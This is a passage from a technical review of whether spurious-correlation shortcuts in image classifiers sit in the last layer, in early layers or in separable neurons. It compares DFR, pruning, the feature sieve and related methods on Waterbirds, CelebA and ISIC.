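4. Fit a logistic regression from $z_i$ to the label $y_i=\pm1$ by minimising
$$\|w\|_1 + C\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right).$$
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times with new random draws and average the resulting weights.

Because the background predicts nothing in the balanced set, putting weight on a water neuron no longer lowers the loss. The penalty $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero. This guards against fitting noise, since Waterbirds leaves only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 neurons. The constant $C$ sets how much errors count relative to the penalty. The researchers chose it by fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. Averaging over several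 draws uses images that a single draw would discard. On CelebA, one draw gave 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

In 2022 the natural comparison was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss. It needs a group label for every training image. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50s.

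| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| DFR without the penalty on weights | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| DFR, extractor trained without minority images | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| DFR, extractor trained from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| DFR, extractor trained only on ImageNet | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |

DFR thus matched group DRO with far fewer labels. Average accuracy, with groups weighted by their training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, as expected when a classifier stops relying on a cue that usually predicts the correct label.

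To refit the last layer of the extractor trained without minority images, the researchers used a balanced part of the training set, so the minority images in that part were new to the extractor. The same refit reached only 80.7% on CelebA when the extractor had already trained on those images. Networks produce different features for minority images they have trained on than for new ones, which fits the evidence that they memorise such images. A last layer fitted to the features of the images already used in training therefore works less well on new images.

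Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last block of layers from scratch on the balanced data, which gave 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA. Retraining the entire network from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%. These results favour repairing the last layer when only a few hundred images are available. They are weak evidence of where the shortcut was, because a network that starts with millions of untrained weights would do badly on so small a set in any case.

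### Do robust training methods improve the features?

If only the last layer's weighting of features is wrong, methods that train the whole network against the cue should yield no better features than standard training does. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by using DFR to retrain the last layer of networks trained with several methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After DFR, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Across four image and two text datasets, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after DFR. DFR also did not improve the best group DRO networks on the standard benchmarks, presumably because their last layers already weighted the features well.

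The same refitting procedure gives better evidence about the effect of weight decay than how much a layer's weights shrink. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it. Weight decay had evidently reduced the last layer's reliance on the cue without improving the features.

Architecture and pretraining mattered more than the training method. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after DFR when it was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one. But a version pretrained only on the larger ImageNet reached 94% without training its extractor on Waterbirds, and just 94.3% with that training. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning,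 which also weakens it as evidence for the last-layer view. CelebA is stronger evidence because training the extractor on it raised the ResNet-50's result from 73.1% to 88.3%, and even an extractor that started from random weights reached 85.0%.

### Fine-tuning choices and the size of the gain

The apparent gain from DFR depends on how badly the original network performs, which varies with training details unrelated to groups. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared ways of balancing the classes while fine-tuning a pretrained network: discarding images from the larger class (subsetting), drawing images from the smaller class more often (upsampling), or giving their loss more weight (upweighting).

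On CelebA, upsampling and upweighting worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued. The researchers suspect overfitting to the few blond men, whom these methods emphasise heavily. Subsetting avoided the collapse because it discards only people who are not blond, which raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did harm on Waterbirds, where cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. A mixture of subsetting and upsampling did best there, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. It discards landbirds until they outnumber waterbirds two to one, then corrects the remaining imbalance by upsampling. Larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable balancing method.

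Much of the damage from a poor training choice seems to be in the last layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that refitting the last layer on class-balanced data after upweighted training on CelebA matched the accuracy of the best balancing method. Izmailov and colleagues also found that DFR recovered worst-group accuracy in group DRO networks where it had deteriorated late in training.

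However, the features are not equally good for all groups. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's penultimate-layer outputs scatter along their main direction. Within a class, the minority group's outputs almost always scattered more than the majority group's, even after class balancing. The class with the greater difference in scatter usually also had the larger accuracy gap between groups, but this correlation does not establish that the scatter causes the errors. Refitting the last layer leaves the scatter in place, though it may find a direction in which the scatter matters less.

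### The need for balanced data and group labels

DFR requires someone to know the cue and label it in a held-out set. All but one of the correction methods compared in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also need group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that nearly every rival method uses a group-labelled validation set to choose its settings, and that these labels are more useful for training the last layer. This is a fair defence on benchmarks, but it doesn't help anyone who hasn't yet discovered the cue.

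An earlier result by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar suggested that refitting the last layer helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced across groups as the training set, provided that the classes are balanced. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the explanation was neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class converge on the class average. Majority-group images would dominate that average, and refitting on held-out images, which do not collapse, would give a fairer boundary. But Hill and colleagues found no collapse, even after training for more than three times as long as usual.

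They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images in both stages, from 0.05 to 1. Last-layer retraining clearly beat standard training only when its held-out set was better balanced than the original training set. At any given ratio, its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at that ratio. The result still supports the last-layer view, because balancing the data for the whole network achieved little more than balancing it for the last layer alone.

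Methods without group labels must therefore find some substitute for balance. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class, $\gamma$ sets how strongly errors count, and $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for class size. With $\gamma=4$, an image whose correct class received a probability of 5% counts about 37 times as much as one at 95%. Minority images tend to be the ones with low probabilities, so Hill and colleagues describe the method as implicit group balancing.

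Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, instead look for the shortcut in the penultimate layer's outputs. They collect held-out images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, on the idea that landbirds mistaken for waterbirds share something with real waterbirds that isn't part of the class. They then learn a small set of directions that preserve the network's answers when the outputs are projected onto them. Finally, they refit the last layer to minimise its ordinary loss divided by its loss on the projected outputs. This favours a layer that classifies images correctly from the full outputs but fails when given only the suspected shortcut.

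Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. A simpler refit with only class labels reached 90.3% and 72.2%. The near tie on Waterbirds is unsurprising because its validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so refitting on it provides balanced data without background labels. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, which makes CelebA the better test. But the gain on CelebA may not come entirely from finding the shortcut, since Zheng and colleagues found that randomly chosen directions also helped on a set of chest X-rays.

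Two methods change other parts of the procedure. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) restricts the last layer's update to a small subspace, which it selects using the original network's probabilities for the correct labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) blurs each training image and splits every class by whether the blur changes the prediction. It then draws equally from the resulting groups and retrains the whole network from its initial weights. If this method succeeds, that would show that the guessed groups are useful, but not that the fault lies in the last layer.

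### Core features that are missing from the last layer's input

Retraining the last layer can't restore a core feature that the extractor never learned. In the table above, it reaches only 53.9% with the extractor trained on Waterbirds from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size, since 4,800 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. They therefore accept that last-layer retraining depends on a good extractor, but they don't blame the spurious correlation for a bad one.

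Lack of data is a harder explanation to defend for their texture experiment. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture rather than shape, and on images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed raised the figure to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on that version reached 81.4%. Both had more than a million images available, so most of the difference must come from the features.

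A core feature may also exist in the network without reaching the last layer in usable form. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the step that averages each channel over all positions, which merges a bird and its background into one number. It replaces the average with a learned weighting of positions and trains this together with the last layer. Both methods keep the extractor frozen, so they still rely on standard training to learn the core feature, but they don't place the fault in the last layer alone.

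### Does reweighting work by pruning?

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert offer another explanation of why DFR works. When they applied it to ResNet-50s, 65% of the last layer's weights were exactly zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the ISIC skin images. They infer that DFR switches off many irrelevant neurons but keeps some that respond to both the spurious cue and the core feature.

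The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the penalty on weights is designed to produce them. A fit with this penalty generally has no more non-zero weights than training images, and the balanced ISIC set has at most 240 images for 2,048 neurons. At least 88% of the weights would therefore be zero whatever the neurons encoded. Without the penalty, DFR still gains 12.8 points on Waterbirds, compared with 18.0 with it, and 39.1 points on CelebA, compared with 41.4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from changing the weights rather than deleting them, although pruning helps.

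Their ISIC results raise a different doubt. DFR increased accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, which made them the new worst group. In both classes, accuracy was now higher on images with a patch, at 98.6% for malignant lesions and 95.8% for benign ones. This may be because the researchers had to paste patches into the malignant images, whereas the benign patches are real. A last layer that learned to tell pasted patches from photographed ones would do well on both groups with patches while still relying on the patch.

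## The view that biased features sit in early convolutional and normalisation layers

Last-layer retraining reduces the weight on the spurious cue but leaves it in the features. An alternative is to suppress the cue near the input, where a single filter may be enough to compute it. The case for this is strongest when the cue has no shape. In BiasedMNIST, a first-layer filter that adds the red values and subtracts the green and blue ones gives a large output across a red background. The average of that channel separates red backgrounds from green or blue ones, whereas distinguishing a 3 from an 8 takes several layers that combine strokes into loops. Textures, watermark strokes, and corruptions such as fog or blur also change local pixel patterns, so shallow filters can detect them too.

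Later layers then receive the pattern, and a normalisation layer can strengthen or weaken it by rescaling its channel. The first normalisation layer of a ResNet-18 has only 64 scales and 64 shifts. A few parameters near the input could therefore control how much of the cue reaches the rest of the network, but this does not show that they do so in trained networks.

### Where pruning removes an image corruption

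In *Debiasing surgeon*, Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024) froze the weights of ResNet-18s after standard training, then used balanced data to learn which ones to delete. The aim was for the network to still predict the class while an auxiliary classifier could no longer recover the spurious cue from the penultimate layer. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, the deletions were concentrated in the first few layers, which Nahon and colleagues suggest is because a corruption is a simple filter applied to the image. On CelebA's hair-colour task, the deletions were spread over all layers.

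On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at a correlation of 99.5%, deleting 6.9% of the weights raised accuracy on balanced images from 20.5% to 51.6%. The auxiliary classifier's accuracy at identifying the corruption fell from 89.7% to 10.0%, which is chance level for ten corruptions. The network's use of the corruption evidently depended on a small set of weights. Some of the deleted weights must have been in the second half of the network, because the first convolution and the first four of the eight blocks contain only about 680,000 of a ResNet-18's 11.2 million weights, or 6.1%.

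The CelebA profile is less informative. There the procedure deleted 49% of the weights, but it also deleted 47% when the task was to recognise glasses, even though the auxiliary classifier could predict gender only at chance level before any pruning. Many deletions therefore probably had nothing to do with gender. A network can lose many weights with little loss of accuracy, and a learned mask may remove them wherever they are. The profile therefore doesn't establish that gender is spread over the whole network.

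Interventions near the input also cannot show which layers training changed to produce a shortcut. All cues enter the network through its first layers, so deleting the weights that detect fog would stop the shortcut even if training had created it entirely in the later layers, by linking fog to a class. The pruning profile therefore shows only where pruning can block the cue.

### What the normalisation experiments measure

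There is little direct evidence about normalisation layers. The most relevant experiment is a supplementary one by De Moura Matos and colleagues, who weren't trying to locate the cue. Their BiasedMNIST network has four convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation and a threshold. After standard training, they learned which channels to delete, using the biased training set with extra weight on minority images. In one variant they also updated the normalisation layers' running means and variances, and in a second they did this and trained the layers' scales and shifts too. The table shows accuracy on balanced test images.

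| Network | 99% correlation | 99.5% | 99.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.9% | 75.1% | 66.1% |
| Pruned | 96.1% | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| Pruned, means and variances updated | 97.3% | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Pruned, scales and shifts trained as well | 96.9% | 92.2% | 90.1% |

Updating the means and variances added between 1.2 and 3.2 points. This gain may have little to do with the cue, because deleting channels changes the inputs to later layers and the stored values no longer fit. Training the scales and shifts as well lost most of the gain. If badly set scales were the main cause of the shortcut, training them on the reweighted data should have helped.

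However, pruning had already made much of the improvement that better scales could make. In this network, deleting a channel has the same effect as setting its scale and shift to zero. Choosing whether to keep or delete each of the 240 channels raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.8% at the strongest correlation. Suitable scales and shifts could therefore have repaired the network at least as well as pruning did, with every filter left unchanged. This is the best support in these results for the normalisation view, but it concerns how to repair the network rather than where the shortcut arose. It also isn't specific to early layers, since the 240 channels come from all four layers.

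Looking for unusually large scales would not settle the question either. In a network without skip connections, doubling a channel's scale and shift while halving the next layer's weights on that channel leaves every prediction unchanged. A better test would be to freeze everything except the scales and shifts and tune them on balanced data, first in the early layers and then in the later ones. De Moura Matos and colleagues did not test changing the normalisation layers without pruning.

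### Why results on ordinary domain shift do not settle the matter

De Moura Matos and colleagues tried updating the normalisation layers because this can work well in domain adaptation, where a network is used on images that differ from its training images. In ordinary domain shift, the images may differ in ways that don't involve any cue that predicted the label in training.

Re-estimating a channel's mean corrects a change that all images share, but it can't remove a cue that distinguishes some images from others. Suppose a channel outputs 10 for foggy images and 0 for clear ones, and the network has trained only on clear images. If all the new images are foggy, re-estimating raises the mean from 0 to 10, and subtracting it gives foggy images the value that clear images had in training. Now suppose that fog was a cue for "ship" in training and that half of the test images are foggy. The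 mean is 5, and subtracting it leaves foggy images at 5 and clear ones at −5, so later layers can still tell them apart and predict "ship" from the fog.

A similar caution applies to *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2023), in which Lee, Chen and colleagues tuned only some of a pretrained network's layers on data from a new distribution. For image corruptions, tuning the first few layers worked best, which fits the idea that a low-level change is best handled near the input. But a corruption that is new to the network differs from one it has learned to use as a sign of the class. The best layers to tune also depended on the type of shift, which counts against a general rule that repairs should start with the early layers.

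### The feature sieve

In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) assume that simple features become available in early layers, spread through the later ones and keep the network from learning complex features. Their method attaches a small auxiliary classifier to an intermediate layer. While the main network trains as usual, this classifier learns to predict the label from the layer's outputs. Its gradient does not reach the main network, so the classifier can use only what the network already computes.

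At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary classifier and updates only the layers below it, so as to minimise a forgetting loss

$$L_f=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\log\hat y_c ,$$

where $n$ is the number of classes and $\hat y_c$ is the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to class $c$. The loss is smallest when all classes get the same probability. With two classes, it is 1.52 if the auxiliary classifier gives them 95% and 5%, and 0.69 if it gives them 50% each. The lower layers must therefore stop supplying whatever made the prediction possible. They could also satisfy a frozen classifier by encoding the same information in a different form, which is one reason to keep retraining it between erasures.

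The procedure needs no labels for the cue, but it erases whatever predicts the class label at the chosen depth, including core features that are easy to compute. Tiwari and Shenoy use validation accuracy to choose the auxiliary classifier's position and size and the strength of the erasure. They warn that "simple", "spurious" and "early-layer" don't always mean the same thing.

They first tested the method on two-part images that paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, so that both halves always matched the label. After standard training, the network ignored the vehicle. A linear classifier could still partly recover the vehicle from early layers, but less well from later ones. The sieve made the digit harder to recover from early layers and the vehicle easier to recover from later ones.

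The network's predictions improved much less than this suggests. When the digits in the test images were random, accuracy was 62.4% with the sieve and 58.1% without it, where guessing gives 50%. When the vehicles were random, accuracy fell from 100% without the sieve to 48.9% with it. The sieve removed the shortcut, but the network learned little about vehicles in its place. The method did far better with an easier core feature. On red 0s and green 1s, accuracy with random colours rose from 57.0% to 99.5%.

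The sieve also improved results on photographs. In the BAR dataset, each of six human activities appears in a typical setting during training, such as climbing on rock, and in a different one at test time, such as climbing on ice. The training set has no minority images. The sieve raised accuracy from standard training's 35.3% to 65.8% when the validation images came from the training set, and from 51.9% to 72.1% when they came from the test set. Changing only the validation images therefore raised the accuracy of standard training by over 16 points. On CelebA, the sieve raised average accuracy over the four groups from 70.3% to 89.0%. On nine broad classes from ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 90.8% to 97.8% on ordinary images, and from 24.9% to 40.0% on a collection of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong.

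In the CelebA network, the sieve made gender harder to recover, particularly from the upper layers, as expected if lower layers supply the cue to upper ones. But as with pruning, blocking a cue in the lower layers does not show that the shortcut was created there.

### Clustering shallow features and learning from deep ones

To motivate their method in *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18s to predict attributes of CelebA portraits, such as blond hair, then fitted linear classifiers to recover gender from different depths. Gender was generally harder to recover from deeper layers, and they conclude that shallow layers are the better place to look for cues. How well a linear classifier recovers a cue is weak evidence about where the cue sits. It matters more whether the cue becomes easier or harder to recover with depth, relative to the core feature.

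The eight blocks of a ResNet-18 form four stages. Debiasify adds a second classifier after the second stage, trains both classifiers for a few epochs, and then clusters the images of each class by their second-stage outputs. One cluster of people who aren't blond might contain mostly men, for example. Training then continues with an extra penalty

$$\sum_y\sum_k D^2(P_y,P_{k,y}),$$

where $P_{k,y}$ is the distribution of shallow outputs in cluster $k$ of class $y$, and $P_y$ is the distribution of deep outputs for the whole class. The distance $D$, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the averages of many functions under the two distributions and is zero when they agree. Since all clusters of a class must match the same deep distribution, they must also become more like one another, which should remove the cue that separates them. Another term brings the shallow classifier's predictions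 into line with the deep classifier's. The process of training one part of a network to match another is called self-distillation.

Bayasi and colleagues also applied the clustering and matching to other stages, and tried leaving out the matching penalty. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The cue is gender in the two CelebA tasks and skin tone in Fitzpatrick, a set of clinical photographs of skin conditions.

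| Training | Double chin (CelebA) | Necklace (CelebA) | Waterbirds | Fitzpatrick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.3% | 2.7% | 73.3% | 36.7% |
| Debiasify without cluster matching | 69.9% | 56.4% | 83.3% | 46.5% |
| Matching at stage 1 | 78.1% | 61.8% | 85.4% | 57.8% |
| Matching at stage 2 (default) | 78.7% | 61.0% | 87.8% | 59.2% |
| Matching at stage 3 | 77.6% | 59.2% | 86.4% | 58.3% |
| Matching at stages 1, 2 and 3 | 80.6% | 62.3% | 87.4% | 60.3% |

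The method clearly works, and its result on Waterbirds is slightly above the 85.3% that Bayasi and colleagues measured for group DRO, which uses cue labels. But the results are weak evidence that biased features sit in early layers. Switching between the first, second and third stages changed worst-group accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and the third of the network's four stages is not really early.

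Removing the cue from shallow features also accounts for less than half of the improvement on most of the tasks. Without cluster matching, the method still achieved 69% of its gain on Waterbirds and 85% and 92% of its gains on the two CelebA tasks. That part must come from the additional classifier, the agreement between the two sets of predictions, or other differences in training. Cluster matching contributed more than half of the gain only on Fitzpatrick.

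### Evidence that the last layers are more biased

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Approach for Unbiased Learning on Unknown Biases*, found the strongest signs of bias at the other end of the network. They trained classifiers to recognise gender from portraits in which nearly all the women had long hair and nearly all the men short hair. They then compared each layer's activity on portraits that fit this pattern with its activity on portraits that reversed it.

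Their measure starts with the average activation of the most active channel in each layer, divided by the largest such value in the network. They trained each network five times from different initial weights and, for each layer, divided the smallest of the five results by the largest. A layer's degree of bias is the difference between this ratio on the usual portraits and on the reversed ones. If a layer's values ranged from 0.8 to 1.0 on the usual portraits and from 0.5 to 1.0 on the reversed ones, the ratios would be 0.8 and 0.5, and the degree of bias would be 0.3. In both VGG11, an older convolutional network, and ResNet-18, the last layer measured had a far higher degree of bias than the others.

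This does not contradict the finding that gender is easier to recover from shallow layers of a hair-colour classifier, because Jeon and colleagues measured variation between training runs. A layer scores highly when its activity on reversed portraits varies more between runs than its activity on usual ones. Late layers are close to the prediction, so their activity could vary more just because the five networks disagree about unfamiliar combinations. An early layer could represent hair length perfectly and still score zero if it did so in a similar way in every run.

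Jeon and colleagues then used the early layers to repair the network. They froze it, processed the outputs of five layers separately and averaged the resulting predictions. With VGG11, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 78.7% on a balanced test set and from 51.2% to 58.2% on reversed portraits. Without an additional trained convolution to process the early outputs, accuracy was 75.6% and 51.8%, almost the same as the original network's. The early layers apparently contained information for recognising gender without relying on hair length, but not in a form that a simple classifier could use. Hameed and colleagues likewise improved worst-group accuracy by giving the final classifier features from all layers.

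### Is a shallow network the same as an early layer?

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) argue in *DeNetDM* that deeper networks rely more on spurious cues than shallow ones do, the reverse of what one might expect if those cues sat mainly in early layers. They describe a feature by its rank, the number of independent directions needed to represent it. Background colour has a low rank and the shape of a digit has a higher one. Deeper networks tend to keep fewer directions, so they are more likely to lose a feature that needs many.

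Their proof of this is faulty. To get the probability that a layer drops a feature, they divide the number of ways to drop any directions by the number of ways that include the feature's own. If a layer drops five of ten directions and the feature occupies two, this gives 252/10, or 25.2, but a probability can't exceed 1. The claim therefore rests on the experiments.

The first experiments examined fully connected networks with three, four and five layers on coloured digits. Before any training, both colour and digit were harder to recover from the penultimate layer of deeper networks, and the effect was stronger for digit. Early in training, the gap between colour and digit also became larger in the five-layer network than in the three-layer one.

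The method uses this difference by training a deep and a shallow branch together. It adds their outputs and passes the sum to a shared linear classifier. Once the deep branch uses the cue well, most of the remaining loss comes from minority images, and the shallow branch can reduce that loss by learning the core feature. The table shows how each branch performed on its own after joint training with 1% minority images.

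| Dataset | Branch | Majority images | Minority images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 5 layers | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| Coloured digits | 3 layers | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | ResNet-20 | 99.3% | 3.0% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | 3-layer convolutional network | 76.7% | 38.5% |

Branches of equal depth did not reliably separate the cue from the core features. On coloured digits, two five-layer branches averaged 44.9% and 17.3% on minority images, with a standard deviation of 22 points over five runs for the first. When the depths differed, the deeper branch learned the cue whether it had more or fewer parameters than the shallower one. The difference in depth therefore seems to determine which branch becomes biased, at least when the two train together.

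In a second stage, a new deep network trains alongside the frozen biased branch and learns from the shallow branch's predictions. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 with 1% minority images, this method reached 44.2% accuracy, compared with 25.8% for standard training.

A shallow network differs from the early part of a deep one. The last hidden layer of a three-layer network feeds the classifier directly, so training pushes it to separate the classes on its own, whereas the third layer of a ResNet-20 only has to produce features that later layers can use. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues compare the final layers of different networks, not early and late layers within one network.

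Their results are therefore compatible with a deep network that computes colour in its first layer. Its early layers may contain both colour and shape, while its later layers keep the colour and lose much of the shape. Tiwari and Shenoy found this pattern within a single network, where the vehicle became harder to recover in later layers. If this pattern is common, early layers matter mainly because they still contain core features that later layers discard, and less because they contain the cue.

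The two distillation methods also transfer information in opposite directions. Debiasify trains shallow layers to match deep ones, while DeNetDM trains a deep network to match a shallow one. Both improve accuracy on minority images, so neither improvement is enough on its own to show how deep in the network the cue sits.

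## The view that cues occupy separable neurons and subnetworks

If the cue and the core feature occupy different units, a repair can delete the cue's units, wherever they are, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The toy classifier with one neuron for bills and another for water has this structure. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) bases its theory on this structure. It divides the hidden neurons into core neurons and shortcut neurons and assumes that distinct subnetworks model the two features.

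The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that delete parts of a trained network and leave the remaining weights unchanged. If the network then does better on minority images, it must already have contained most of what it needed to classify them. Measurements of single neurons give weaker support.

### The neuron spurious score

To calculate the s-score, Le and colleagues need an outline of the cue in each image $j$, stored as a mask $m_j$ that is 1 on the cue and 0 elsewhere. They use Grad-CAM, a method that computes heatmaps from activations and gradients, to see where in the image neuron $i$ responds. Setting heatmap values above a threshold to 1 and all others to 0 gives a second mask, $b_{ij}$. The score is

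$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $\odot$ multiplies the masks pixel by pixel, and the inner sums run over all pixels. Suppose a neuron's focus region covers 1,000 pixels in each of two images, with 900 of them on the patch in the first image and 300 in the second. Its score is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. If the neuron does not respond at all to a third image, that image counts as zero and the score falls to 0.4.

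Le and colleagues used 50 random training images to score neurons in the penultimate layer of their ISIC ResNet-18, and the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 consistently focused on the patch, and those below 0.2 on the lesion. Neurons in between focused on the patch in some images and the lesion in others.

The score depends on how much of the picture the cue covers. A randomly placed focus region would overlap the cue in proportion to the cue's area, and a background covers far more of a picture than a calibration patch does, so the mean scores of 0.45 on Waterbirds and 0.40 on ISIC are not comparable. The score also depends on which images are used. Only 41% of the ISIC training images contain a patch, so even a neuron that responded only to patches would average about 0.41 over a representative sample. A score of 0.8 must therefore come from images that mostly contain patches.

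### What the heatmaps can miss

In a ResNet, each penultimate neuron is the average of one channel over a 7 by 7 grid. The neuron's Grad-CAM heatmap at the last convolution is that channel's map enlarged to the image's size, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Le and colleagues show a neuron that seems to respond to the edge of a patch but has a low score because its focus region hardly overlaps the patch. Each cell also depends on a large part of the image, so a response on the lesion may come partly from a patch beside it.

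A more general weakness of Grad-CAM is that it averages gradients over all positions, so its heatmap may not reflect the locations the model used (*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, 2020). *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) raises a similar objection, though it notes that Grad-CAM passes an earlier test designed to catch heatmaps that hardly depend on the model. The averaging doesn't distort heatmaps for the ResNet neurons above, because the gradient of an average is the same at every position, but it could for transformers.

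A heatmap cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and then often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. A network trained on the skin-lesion dataset ISIC can similarly treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) reports a controlled case where a network depended strongly on the background even though its heatmaps were well concentrated.

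### Deleting neurons and reweighting them

Le and colleagues tested the high-scoring neurons by cutting their connections to the two classes, without retraining. Accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, rose only from 37% to 40%, a gain of about 25 of the 821 images. When they then refitted the last layer on group-balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 51% with these neurons and 56% without them. The neurons scoring above 0.7 contribute to the shortcut, but most of it remains after they are removed.

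Two other repairs worked much better on the same network. One was DFR and the other was PruSC, a pruning method.

| Repair on ISIC | Worst-group accuracy | Mean s-score | Last-layer weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 | none |
| DFR | 71% | 0.39 | 80% |
| PruSC | 73% | 0.18 | 65% |

DFR dropped four fifths of the last-layer weights, yet the neurons it kept focused on the patch about as much as the original neurons did. PruSC reached nearly the same accuracy with a much lower mean s-score. The mean s-score is evidently a poor measure of how much the predictions depend on the cue.

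One reason is that the score ignores the last layer's weights. A neuron that scores 0.8 counts the same whether its weight is large or close to zero, and two patch neurons with opposite weights can cancel each other out. Le and colleagues suggest that DFR works by changing how neurons combine. A more useful measure would include each neuron's effect on the output. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) counts a neuron as a shortcut neuron only if it both responds to the particular forgery method and strongly affects the decision. It then suppresses these neurons when the detector is in use.

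### PruSC

PruSC, short for "pruning spurious correlations", comes from Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*. It needs no cue labels for training or for choosing settings. Instead, it assumes that images with the same cue lie close together in the penultimate layer's outputs. On CelebA, sorting the training images into eight clusters and labelling each cluster with its most common gender gave the right gender for 97.3% of the images, although the network had trained only on hair colour. The method has four steps:

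1. Sort the training images into clusters by their penultimate-layer outputs.
2. Build a class-balanced set, typically a tenth of the training data. Start with images in clusters where at least 90% of the images belong to another class, since these probably break the correlation. Draw the rest evenly from the remaining clusters.
3. Freeze the network's weights and learn which ones to keep. The loss for this step combines classification error, a penalty on the number of weights kept and a contrastive loss.
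4. Fine-tune the surviving weights on the balanced set for a few epochs.

The contrastive loss compares an image's outputs $z$ with the outputs $z^+$ of images from the same class but other clusters, and with the outputs $z^-$ of images from its own cluster, whatever their class:

$$\ell=\sum_i\log\frac{S^{+}+S^{-}}{s(z,z_i^{+})},\qquad s(u,v)=e^{u\cdot v/\tau}.$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two images' outputs are, and $S^{+}$ and $S^{-}$ are the sums of the similarities between $z$ and all images of the first and second kind. The constant $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss falls when $z$ becomes more similar to the first kind of image and less similar to the second. For example, if dark-haired men and dark-haired women form separate clusters, the loss is lower for weights that mix the two.

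The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50s. For DFR on ISIC, the researchers had to create images of malignant lesions with patches, because the training set has none.

| Repair | Needs cue labels | ISIC | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 34.4% | 49.7% | 74.9% |
| DFR | yes | 77.7% | 88.3% | 91.5% |
| Last layer refitted on PruSC's balanced set | no | 48.8% | 67.7% | 75.5% |
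| PruSC | no | 75.1% | 89.7% | 82.5% |

PruSC came close to DFR on ISIC and slightly surpassed it on CelebA. Refitting the last layer on the same balanced set achieved much less, so the balanced data alone do not explain PruSC's gain.

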